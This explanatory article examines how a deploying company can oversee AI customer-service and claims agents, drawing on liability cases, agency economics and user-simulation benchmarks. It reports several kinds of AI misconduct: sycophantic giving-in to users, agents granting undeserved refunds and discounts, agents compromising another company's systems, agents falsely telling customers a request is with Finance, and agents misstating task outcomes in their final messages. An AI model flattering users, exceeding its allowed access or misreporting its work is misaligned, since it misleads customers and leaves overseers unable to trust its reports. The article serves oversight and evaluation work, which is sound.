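# Overseeing AI agents on behalf of a principal who is not the user

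## Who answers for an AI agent and who sees its work

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks or provides a service with some freedom in how it does so. Businesses use agents to answer customers' questions, write up medical consultations, process insurance claims and place orders. The company that deploys an agent is usually responsible for what it does but takes little part in its daily work. The agent talks with customers or patients, sometimes in thousands of conversations a month, so overseeing it means judging a service that someone else receives.

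The vocabulary comes from law and economics. The *principal* is the party on whose behalf the agent acts and who answers for its performance. The *user* is the person who deals with the agent or receives its service, and the *operator* is the person or organisation that runs it day to day. One party can hold two of these roles. Much of the writing on AI agents treats the user as the principal. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, give the typical examples of a traveller whose agent books a trip and a shopper whose agent looks for deals. But Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that an agent often also acts for the company that deploys it, whose interests can differ from the user's. A principal who is not the user has a harder time judging the agent because it does not receive the service.

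### Three cases

| Agent | Who sees the service | Who sees only its result | Who sees neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airline's website chatbot | The passenger | Staff who process refunds | The managers who answer for the website |
| A hospital's note-writing tool | The clinician and the patient | The next doctor, the billing office | The hospital's management |
| A developer's agent that other firms run | Those firms' customers | The firms, unless they read transcripts | The developer |

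The airline case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in 2024. On November 11, 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights at full fare and applied for the refund on November 17. On February 5, 2023, Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the reply. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Almost three months had passed since the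 conversation, and nothing in the decision suggests that the airline had found the error itself.

In the hospital, the tool listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the patient's record. The clinician runs the tool, so they are its operator. The patient, whose later care depends on the note, is the user. Both were in the room, so the clinician can compare the draft with what the patient said. Management can open any note but usually opens few, and it learns most of what it knows about the tool from the clinicians.

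The developer is the party furthest from the agent's work. The agent may be doing a job that nobody at the company had in mind, for people the company has no contact with, and the developer sees transcripts only if its contracts provide for that. Who counts as the principal can also be disputed. Gabison and Xian note that providers resist liability because they cannot anticipate how their customers will deploy an agent. The opposing argument is that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost, since customers are often badly placed to discover a defect and may be unable to repair it. Contracts and proposed legislation currently assign liability differently. According to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, one of the biggest builders of agents now has terms that make the business customer "solely responsible"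 for the AI's mistakes. A Senate bill announced in October 2026 would instead expose both the builders and the firms that run agents to civil and criminal liability when an agent hacks something.

### Responsibility without having watched

Moffatt took the refund dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He found negligent misrepresentation, which requires that a seller owe the customer a duty of care and carelessly make an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably rely on it and suffer a loss. He ordered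 the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. His reasoning did not depend on whether anyone at the airline had read the conversation.

The standard was reasonable care, though, not liability for every error. An airline with records of how it tested and checked its chatbot could at least have argued that it met that standard. The Civil Resolution Tribunal remarked that Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot.

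The law has not settled how much checking counts as reasonable. The Canadian decision does not bind English courts. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that they would approach a similar dispute in much the same way, but it lists as open questions how often a business should test and audit a chatbot's outputs and when a failure to supervise becomes negligent. The Competition and Markets Authority, a British consumer regulator, takes a firmer position on who answers for an agent. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* says that a business is responsible for an agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or provides the agent, and that a breach of consumer protection law can cost the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

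Gabison and Xian distinguish two ways a principal can be liable in the United States. Vicarious liability follows from the relationship between principal and agent, provided the principal exercises enough control. Negligent supervision follows from the principal's own failure to take reasonable care in monitoring. Failing to monitor the agent is no defence to vicarious liability, and it is more or less what a claimant tries to prove in a negligent supervision case.

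### Hidden action

Good and bad work can look identical by the time they reach the principal. A case is recorded as closed whether the customer received correct advice or believed wrong advice. Economists call this *hidden action*. According to Kenneth Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984), it arises when the principal cannot directly observe what the agent does and the agent's action influences the outcome but does not fully determine it. If it did, the principal could infer the action from the outcome. Arrow's example is the physician, whose diligence the patient cannot check. Patients can recover under a careless doctor or get worse under a careful one.

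A principal learns little from a single outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of conversations end without a complaint when an agent works well, and 90% when it works badly. A principal who thinks the two equally likely and sees one conversation end without a complaint should raise its estimate that the agent works well from 50% to about 51% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90)). It learns much more from a hundred conversations, because it would expect about 5 complaints if the agent works well and 10 if it works badly. But if users do not notice the errors, the complaint rate is the same in both cases, and even ten thousand conversations without a complaint would not help the principal tell whether the agent works well.

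Arrow distinguished this from *hidden information*, where the principal may be able to see the action but lacks an observation that the agent had. The hospital's tool fits that description better, because management can read the note but did not hear the consultation. If the patient mentioned an allergy and the note omits it, management cannot tell from the note alone that the patient has one.

In textbooks, hidden action begins with a conflict of interest. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* gives the example of an employee who would prefer not to work hard. This applies only partly to AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) argues that these agents often fail because they lack competence, not motivation, as when a customer service agent meets an unfamiliar situation and gives wrong information about company policy. On Kolt's account, the economists'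 standard remedy of tying pay to results also does not readily work on software with no financial interest of its own. The principal therefore relies more on measurement than an employer would.

A competent agent can also act wrongly. Dickinson Wright quote OpenAI's explanation of an incident in which its agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company: "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". In such a case, the principal may get exactly the result they wanted, and the fault lies in how the agent got it. Riedl and Desai describe a subtler hypothetical case. A user wants an item for under $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and $450 but buys at $450 because the company that deploys the agent has a deal with that seller. The user sees only that the purchase was within budget.

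### Direct supervision and indirect oversight

*Direct supervision* means that the principal, or an inspector it appoints, examines the service itself, live or from full records. *Indirect oversight* means judging the service from tests, scores, questionnaires and reports without examining it. Unlike Arrow's physician, an AI agent can leave a complete transcript. Its actions still often go unread because of the cost of review or, for the developer, a lack of access. Even a full transcript may not settle whether the agent was right, since that can depend on facts outside the conversation.

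An insurer's claims agent might handle 10,000 conversations a month. Policyholders use it to report a loss, ask what their policy covers and find out which documents to send. Claims staff run it and take over the conversations it cannot finish, and one manager is answerable for it. If it takes five minutes to read a transcript and check it against the policy, checking all of them takes about 833 hours a month, roughly the full working time of five people. A manager who spent one eight-hour day a month on this could check 96, just under 1%. According to Kolt, direct monitoring is costly for principals in general, and the performance metrics they might use instead can be uninformative or misleading.

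Four kinds of evidence are available to the manager without reading the conversations:

- Tests with simulated users, in which a language model plays a policyholder and the tester checks how the agent deals with the claim.
- Transcript scores, in which a second language model, a *model judge*, reads real conversations and grades them.
- Questionnaires, in which policyholders rate the service or answer questions about it.
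- Operator reports, in which the claims staff describe what goes wrong and how often they have to step in.

All of these are *proxy evaluations*, measurements that stand in for the quality of the real service, and each leaves out something different. A simulated test runs the real agent but without a real policyholder. A model judge is given the real conversation but perhaps not what later happened to the claim. Questionnaires cover only the people who answer them, and operator reports cover only what staff noticed and thought worth reporting.

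### Satisfaction and task success

It also matters what a proxy stands in for. *Satisfaction* is how good the user, or someone rating in the user's place, says the service was. *Task success* means the agent did what the user needed, within the principal's rules. On November 11, 2022, Moffatt had no obvious reason to rate the chatbot badly. Its reply was clear and answered the question, and Moffatt relied on it enough to book a flight the same day. But the task had failed because the reply was false, and a rating at the end of the chat could not have shown that.

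An error that users dislike comes to light faster. In April 2025 the support bot of Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, told a developer that each subscription now covered only one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that no such policy existed and that the story was circulating on Hacker News and Reddit before the company's correction reached users. Both bots had misstated a policy, but Cursor's customers had reason to protest at once, unlike Moffatt, who had reason to go ahead and buy the ticket. Users can also be dissatisfied with an agent that has done its job. An insurer's agent that correctly explains that a policy excludes flood damage may well get a one-star rating.

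### The base failure rate

Even a proxy that does track task success is hard to interpret alone. The missing number is the *base failure rate*, the share of all cases in a pool that failed, before anyone uses a score or rating to select among them. Suppose the insurer's manager has a model judge that flags 80% of the conversations that failed and, by mistake, 10% of those that went well. With 10,000 conversations, what a flag means depends almost entirely on how many failures there were to begin with:

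| Base failure rate | Failed conversations | Failures flagged | Sound conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. At a base failure rate of 1%, more than nine in ten flags are false alarms, compared with one in three at 20%. The number of flags is also a poor guide to change over time. If the agent's failure rate drops from 5% to 1%, failures fall by four fifths, but flags fall by only about one fifth, from 1,350 to 1,070.

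A reassuring score should also be compared with the base rate. If 5% of conversations fail, nearly 99% of those the judge passes are sound. But 95% of all conversations are sound, so the judge's approval raises the chance that a conversation is sound by less than four percentage points. The manager could estimate the base failure rate from the number of flags, but only if they knew how often the judge misses a failure and how often it flags a sound conversation. Measuring those two rates requires a set of conversations for which someone has established what happened.

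## Whose complaints can be relied on

The insurer's manager can establish what happened in only a small share of conversations, so it matters which ones they look at. Complaints are the easiest guide, because policyholders who think the agent made a mistake pick out the case themselves. Political scientists call this "fire alarm" oversight, as opposed to "police patrol" oversight. It works only for failures that somebody notices and wants to report. A policyholder who is wrongly refused a refund may notice and complain, but one who receives a refund by mistake has little reason to report it, though they may well notice.

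The economist Canice Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, separates users who want the same outcome as the principal from users who want something else. Letting the first group report mistakes improves decisions, more so when they are better informed. Reports from the second group can make things worse, and restricting complaints can be efficient.

### Users who want what the principal wants

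Suppose an agent's decision is right with probability *q*. The user's own view of the case is right with probability *s*, and the user complains when it differs from the agent's decision. The principal sees only the decision and whether the user complained, but can find out the truth by investigating, at a cost.

A complaint can arise in two ways. Either the agent was wrong and the user noticed, which has probability *s*(1 − *q*), or the agent was right and the user was mistaken, which has probability *q*(1 − *s*). The chance that the agent made an error, given a complaint, is therefore

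*s*(1 − *q*) / [*q*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *q*)].

Silence can also mean that both were right or both were wrong, so the chance of an error after silence is

(1 − *s*)(1 − *q*) / [*qs* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)].

Both formulas assume that the user is as likely to judge the case correctly when the agent is wrong as when it is right. With *q* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.7, 10,000 decisions divide like this:

| | User complains | User stays silent | All decisions |
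|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrong | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Agent right | 2,400 | 5,600 | 8,000 |
| Chance of an error | 37% | 10% | 20% |

Users complain after 70% of the errors. Most complaints are still mistaken, but a case with a complaint is almost four times as likely to contain an error as one without. If users were right 90% of the time, the chance of an error would be 69% with a complaint and 3% without one. The agent's base failure rate also matters, as it did for the model judge. If the agent is right 95% of the time and users are right 70% of the time, only 11% of complaints are correct.

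*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models a principal who chooses the probability *r* of learning the truth about a case, at a cost *k*(*r*) that rises more steeply as *r* increases. If correcting an error is worth 1, the principal should raise *r* until its marginal cost equals the chance of an error. When *k*(*r*) = *r*²/2, this means investigating each case with a probability equal to its chance of error. In the example, the principal would investigate 37% of complaints and 10% of silent cases. These 2,000 investigations would uncover about 574 errors, compared with 400 if the same number were spread at random.

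### Users who want something else

Now suppose the insurer lets the agent decide requests for premium refunds, and every policyholder wants the refund whether or not the policy allows it. Half of 10,000 requests deserve a refund, and the agent is again right 80% of the time in each half. It wrongly refuses 1,000 people and wrongly pays another 1,000. About 700 of the people wrongly refused complain. Nobody complains about an undeserved refund, so only about 35% of the errors lead to a complaint.

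A manager who tracked only the share of complaints that turned out to be justified would see no difference between the two groups of users. Another 1,200 people complain after a correct refusal, so 700 of 1,900 complaints are justified, which is 37%, the same as before. The groups differ in the cases where nobody complains. When the agent grants a refund and the policyholder doesn't complain, the chance of an error is still 20%, because the policyholder would have said nothing whether or not the refund was correct.

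This also assumes that people complain only when they think the agent was wrong. In Prendergast's account, that depends on how burdensome it is to complain. If it is too burdensome, nobody complains. If it is almost effortless, everyone the agent refuses complains, and a complaint is no longer evidence that the refusal was wrong. In the refund example, there would be 5,000 complaints, 1,000 of them justified, so a complaint would leave the chance of an error at the base rate of 20%. The complaints would still expose every wrong refusal, and therefore half of all errors instead of 35%.

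American health insurance shows how errors can go unreported when few people complain. In 2024, Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people on the federal Medicare programme, fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for advance approval of treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), patients or their providers appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those, or roughly 380,000. Nobody appealed against the other 3.6 million. Those refusals were probably sounder on average, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but if even a fifth of them were wrong, the unreported errors would outnumber the reversals by nearly two to one. KFF notes that a reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake, because the original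 request may have lacked documents.

Appeals were rarer still in the plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counted about 263,000 appeals against 85 million denied claims, well under 1%, and insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials. Appeals may be rare partly because people don't know their rights. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of consumers believed they could take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

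The share of complaints that prove justified varies too much for a principal to rely on a figure from elsewhere. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal marketplace. The review process may explain some of that gap. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent body, which gives the plan a reason to review the appeal more carefully. South Africa's financial ombud decided only 12% of non-life insurance complaints for the consumer in 2024, according to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk*.

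AI is making complaints easier to write. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that up to a third of a recent sample of complaints to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service appeared to be written by AI or with heavy help from it. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes public bodies struggling with the volume, now that complaining no longer takes the time and research that used to discourage weak cases. The same tools help people with good cases who would otherwise have struggled to explain them. An insurer should therefore expect complaints about more of its wrong refusals, but should treat each complaint as weaker evidence that a refusal was wrong. Complaints will still reveal almost nothing about undeserved refunds.

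### Why the agent is tempted to give in

So far the agent's behaviour has been fixed. Prendergast's 2003 paper is about human officials, such as benefit officers, tax inspectors and police, who respond to oversight. The official wants to avoid an investigation that finds a mistake. Users in this version always know the right answer (*s* = 1) but complain only when the official wrongly refuses them.

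Take an official who believes that a request should be refused. If they refuse, they are wrong with probability 1 − *q*, in which case the user complains and the principal investigates with probability *r*(complaint). If they grant the request anyway, they are wrong with probability *q*, but nobody complains, and they are found out only if the principal happens to check that grant, which has probability *r*(grant). The official refuses honestly only if

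(1 − *q*) × *r*(complaint) ≤ *q* × *r*(grant).

Harsher punishment does not help, because the size of the penalty cancels out. With *q* = 0.8 and the cost of investigation used above, an efficient principal investigates 20% of grants and every complaint, since every complaint is justified. Refusing then carries a 20% risk of a penalty (0.2 × 1) and granting the refund carries a 16% risk (0.8 × 0.2), so the official does better by granting a refund they believe the user shouldn't get.

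Better-informed users can create this temptation where it did not exist. Suppose users are right 70% of the time, as in the 2002 setting. The principal investigates 37% of complaints and 10% of refusals that draw no complaint, so an honest refusal carries a risk of about 6%, compared with 16% for giving in. As users learn more, they catch more wrong refusals and the principal takes their complaints more seriously, but undeserved grants remain just as hard to find. With these numbers, the official starts to give in once users are right about 95% of the time. If the principal never checks grants, giving in carries no risk, and the official prefers it however little users know.

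The principal can restore honest refusals by making complaints less dangerous and grants less safe. In the example, the best it can do is investigate 95% of complaints instead of all of them, and 24% of grants instead of 20%. Prendergast derives several consequences that look like ordinary bureaucratic failings:

- The principal ignores some complaints that it knows are justified.
- It checks more of the cases in which nobody complained than their chance of error warrants.
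- Oversight leans against users. Per 10,000 requests, about 48 wrong refusals now stand that the principal would otherwise have corrected, and it takes back about 238 undeserved refunds instead of 200.
- It investigates more and corrects less, with about 2,140 investigations instead of 2,000 and 1,190 corrected errors instead of 1,200.
- Decisions take longer than they need to, because an official who has gathered more information is less afraid of a complaint.

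The distortions are small here because the official is usually right. With *q* = 0.6, the principal would investigate 79% of complaints instead of the efficient 100%, and 53% of grants instead of the efficient 40%. Counterintuitively, the principal therefore ignores more of the valid complaints when the official is less competent. The principal can also give up on motivating the official and investigate efficiently. In a version of the example where an official who makes no effort is right half the time, this is better unless effort raises *q* above about 0.53.

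Prendergast found some evidence of the temptation in Los Angeles. In 1998 the city's police department began to investigate all complaints against officers more seriously, and it suspended or dismissed more than 10% of its officers. By 2001 narcotics arrests had fallen by roughly half. This fits the model's prediction, because suspects complain about being arrested but not about being left alone. However, the evidence compares a single department before and after the change, and other things may also have reduced arrests.

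### Does an AI agent feel the same pressure?

An AI agent has no career to protect. But developers train agents on feedback, and companies choose between versions by comparing their results. Either practice can favour agents that give in. Suppose the insurer tests two versions on the refund requests above. One tries to follow the policy, makes 2,000 errors and draws 1,900 complaints. The other grants every request, makes 5,000 errors and draws no complaints. If the insurer chose the version with fewer complaints, it would get more than twice as many errors.

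This pressure is in one respect cruder than the pressure on Prendergast's officials, whom the principal penalises only when an investigation shows a mistake. An agent judged by its number of complaints or bad ratings is also penalised for every correct refusal that annoyed somebody.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training has this effect. They study sycophancy, a language model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. In a common form of training, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of replies, then adjust the language model towards replies that score well. In the idealised case, training multiplies each reply's probability by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is now the reply's reward and *β* is the strength of training, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Under weak training, sycophancy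 rises if replies that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than replies that correct the user.

The theorem covers any behaviour, so it would also apply to undeserved refunds if raters preferred them. Suppose a model grants such a refund 40% of the time, and training gives granting twice the weight of refusing. The rate rises to 57% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6)). A model that started at 2% would rise only to about 4%, so the training would do less harm to an agent that is already firm about the policy. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards favouring agreement were common.

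Developers who used reactions from real users have seen something similar. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a live test of models trained to attract "Love" reactions. The models got more of them and their tone became more positive and bubbly, but the most heavily trained version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that its developers decided not to train directly on such signals, partly because users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. OpenAI had already withdrawn a GPT-4o update that showed how training on such signals can lead to flattery.

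Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that ratings are not the main source of the problem. They measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three benchmarks. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This doesn't contradict Shapira and colleagues, whose result concerns when preference training makes sycophancy worse, not where it began. Still, a principal shouldn't assume an agent is firm just because nobody trained it on customer ratings.

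Instructions can have the same effect. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested how agents handle retail requests where the policy is ambiguous. Across all the models tested, agents told to be very helpful refused customers less often than agents told to be direct. Depending on the model, they instead gave a full refund, a partial refund or a referral to someone else.

An agent can be too generous to users even when they don't rate it. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had one of them run a small shop, where customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. A second agent added to correct this weakness may share it. When Anthropic later made another AI the shop's chief executive, discounts fell by about 80%, but the new AI approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled.

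Unlike the agents, the companies that sell them have something to lose. Fin, an AI customer service agent, costs $0.99 for each conversation it resolves. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, even if they gave up in frustration. The vendor reverses the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, and doesn't charge when the agent passes a frustrated customer to a human. Even so, a confident wrong answer like the one Jake Moffatt received would have counted as a success that day, and the vendor would have charged for it because the customer didn't complain.

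### Where the comparison with officials fails

An official can change their behaviour as soon as they hear that the principal is checking more grants. An AI agent generally won't, unless the news is added to its instructions or training, or affects which version the company keeps. In Prendergast's 2003 paper, the principal ignores justified complaints only to keep officials honest. The insurer has no reason to copy such distortions if complaints and investigations don't influence how the agent behaves, so the manager can follow up every complaint as far as the chance of an error warrants. When results do feed back into the agent, it is safer to pass on what investigations found, from a sample of grants as well as refusals, and to leave out the number of complaints.

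Software also repeats its mistakes, so an investigation can correct more than the one case it corrects in the model. If the insurer's agent misreads a clause about water damage, it may do so for everyone who asks, and one justified complaint can lead the manager to hundreds of errors. A complaint about an AI agent can therefore be worth investigating even when it is unlikely to be right.

The formulas are also too optimistic because users often get their information from the agent itself. Moffatt believed the false answer about bereavement fares because the chatbot gave it. Suppose users object to 30% of right decisions, as before, but the agent is so persuasive that they object to only 30% of wrong ones too. The chance of an error is then 20% whether or not a user complains, so the principal learns nothing from complaints.

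### Who would report what at the insurer

Prendergast points out that only the user can complain in the model, and that it fits best where the people who lose from a mistake don't know about it or can't organise. Undeserved refunds fit well, since other policyholders eventually pay for them through their premiums and never hear of the cases. More people see other failures. Claims staff notice some that policyholders miss, though they may have their own reasons to keep quiet.

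*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which neither the customer nor the operator can be relied on to complain. The operator of a support agent instructs it never to tell customers that a refund was denied, but to say that the request is with Finance. An agent that obeys says this even though nobody has sent Finance anything. The customer would want to report the false statement but can't tell that it's false, and the operator knows it's false but gave the instruction.

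For the insurer's agent, the likely witnesses are these:

| Type of failure | Who sees it | Who would report it |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses a refund that the policy allows | The policyholder, if they know the terms | The policyholder, if the sum is worth the effort |
| It pays a refund that the policy does not allow | Perhaps the policyholder; otherwise only someone who checks the payment against the policy | Almost nobody, unless a check of payments finds it |
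| It says that damage is covered when it is not | Nobody at first; the policyholder and claims staff once there is a claim | The policyholder, possibly months later and after a loss |
| It says that damage is not covered when it is | Often nobody, because the policyholder never claims | Nobody, unless the policyholder gets a second opinion |
| It says that it has passed a claim to staff when it has not | The policyholder, after waiting; staff have no claim to notice | The policyholder, late |
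| It asks for the wrong documents | Claims staff, and the policyholder who has to send them again | Both, though staff may just correct it and move on |
| It stalls claimants because staff told it to | The staff who wrote the instruction | Probably nobody on that team; policyholders would report only the delay |
| It is slow, rude or repetitive | The policyholder | The policyholder, often at once |

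## Testing the agent with simulated users

A test can reveal failures that nobody would report, because the tester decides in advance what the agent should do. If a simulated policyholder asks for a refund that the policy does not allow, the insurer's manager can see immediately whether the agent paid it. The manager can run this test before the agent serves anyone and repeat it after every change.

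In these tests a language model plays the user. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a design that many later tests follow, with one simulated service for an online shop and another for an airline. (The Greek letter is tau.)

### From request to score

Each of the 165 tasks in τ-bench has the same parts:

- A written policy, which tells the agent what it may do, such as when a customer can change an order.
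- A database of invented customers, products and orders or bookings.
- Tools, which are functions the agent can call to read or change the database.
- A hidden goal, which only the simulated user receives. It describes who the user is, what they want and sometimes what they would accept instead.
- An outcome check, which compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one that a correct run would leave.

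Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, reproduce one of the easier shop tasks. The user lives in Philadelphia and wants to swap the desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available. Any price difference should go to a gift card, and the user wants to know how much they will get back in total. A correct run might go like this:

1. The user gives an email address, and the agent finds the account.
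2. The user asks for a cheaper lamp. The agent looks up the order, checks that the policy allows the change and searches the available lamps.
3. The agent names the cheapest lamp and the price difference, and asks the user to confirm.
4. The user confirms. The agent changes the order, sends the difference to the gift card and states the amount.
5. A program checks that the final database contains exactly these changes, then searches the agent's messages for the correct amount. The agent passes only if both are right.

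An agent that picks the second-cheapest lamp fails, even if the conversation was pleasant. But the program checks only the records and whether the agent stated a few required facts. Air Canada's chatbot would have passed a database check because its false answer about bereavement fares changed no records. A search for required words would also miss an extra false sentence. An insurer whose agent explains what a policy covers therefore needs a separate check of what the agent said.

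The test also has a gap when the agent should refuse a refund. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one, so an agent that does nothing passes too. The manager can guard against this by pairing each such task with a nearly identical one in which the policyholder deserves the refund.

In many services, the user also has to act. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telephone company whose simulated customers have a mock phone with 30 tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. The outcome check tests whether the phone works at the end. The tested models succeeded about 20 percentage points less often when they had to talk a customer through the repair than when they controlled everything themselves. An insurer would face the same difficulty when a policyholder has to take and upload photos of damage.

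The mock phone also made the simulated users more reliable, because their answers depended on its actual state. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 16% for these users (6% critical), compared with 40% (12% critical) in the shop. The tasks can contain mistakes too, and according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers released corrected tasks in March 2026 and marked the original version as outdated.

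### Replacing the simulated users with people

Seshadri and colleagues replaced the simulated users with people and kept the agent, the tasks and the outcome check unchanged. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* and compared the results with those of 31 simulators.

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
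| People | Roughly 340, in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria | 451, in the US |
| Tasks | 18 shop tasks | All 165 shop and airline tasks |
| Model behind the agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated users | 50.0% | Up to 77.8% |

With most of the general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tried as simulators, the agent performed better than it did with people. A manager who relied on the simulator with which the agent did best would have expected it to fail in 22% of conversations, when it failed in 36% with people. With four models specially trained to imitate people, the agent scored lower than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions, not to greater realism.

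The simulated users were too helpful. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, a person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. The person took eight turns to finish, and GPT-4o took three. Across the study, 29% of people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often.

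In the smaller study, the average success rates with simulated and real users are close, but the simulated rates were too low on some tasks and too high on others. Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with a simulated user and chose three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average is 50% by design. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants on the tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and with 39.0% on the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

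Chance could explain some of the gap on the hardest tasks. An agent that passes a task one time in five will fail it five times in a row about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), making the task look impossible. The same effect cannot easily explain the fall from 60% to 39%, because 60% was below the average of about 68% for all the shop tasks, although that fall was measured on only three tasks.

Both studies may also overstate how well the agent performs. The participants were playing a role and had nothing at stake, and Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations in which a participant played the role badly. This filtering may have removed some of the confusion that real customers bring.

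### Which users the simulation represented worst

Seshadri and colleagues compared two groups in the US, White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of the first group's tasks and 39.4% of the second's. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4% respectively. The gap between people and simulated users, measured at each level of difficulty and then averaged, was 11.7 percentage points for Standard American English and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English. The difference between the dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because each dialect group was also a racial group, the study cannot show that dialect itself was the cause.

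Among people aged 18 to 34, the simulation was equally poor for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian participants, with an average gap of 18.9 points in each group. The gap was 17.6 for Nigerians, 15.6 for Kenyans and 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English.

The researchers also tried telling the simulator where the user came from, with a typical first name and a city. This reduced the gap by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. A manager therefore can't assume that adding a nationality to the instructions will make the simulated users more like the insurer's customers.

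The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users and 24% of those with people, where the user was usually the source of the problem. User error doesn't excuse the agent, because a policyholder who misunderstands a question still ends up without a valid claim. A developer who studies only simulated failures will see too few cases like this.

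### When the user and the outcome check disagree

Zhou and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants said it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the outcome check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those that passed. Either judgment can be wrong, because users cannot see the database, the check may reject a reasonable alternative, and some of the original tasks had faulty answers.

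Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, studied the disagreement using agents that operate a web browser. They took 74 tasks with precise instructions and had a language model rephrase each one as four of 44 invented characters might. The agent saw only the rephrased request but could ask questions. Across nine models, the average share of requirements met fell from 69% to 44%. It was lowest for the characters aged 65 and over, at 40%.

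The check itself caused some of the drop in scores. In 11% of the cases that lost points, the user had asked to see a draft or take the final step themselves. The agent stopped as requested, and the check counted this as a failure because the original instruction was to finish the job. But in 60% of the cases, the agent acted on the user's request and still got something wrong. In 17%, the user never mentioned the missing requirement.

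The same language model then rated the service in character, on a scale from 1 to 5. Satisfaction and task success came apart in both directions:

- When the agent met every requirement, the simulated user gave the top rating in only 63% of cases, and a 3 or lower in 26%.
- When the agent failed a task that involved taking an action, such as sending an offer, the user believed it was done in 56% of cases. That fell to 27% once the user saw what had changed on the website.

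Among the cases that lost points, the agent's final message misstated the outcome in 45% of information-finding tasks and 26% of action tasks. Users also rated failed actions higher on average when the agent misreported the result (3.47) than when it did not (3.13), excluding cases where the user had asked the agent to stop. A manager who chose between agents by their ratings or closing summaries could therefore end up with the one that overstates its work. If the insurer's agent tells a policyholder that it has passed a claim to staff, the test should check that the claim is in the staff's queue.

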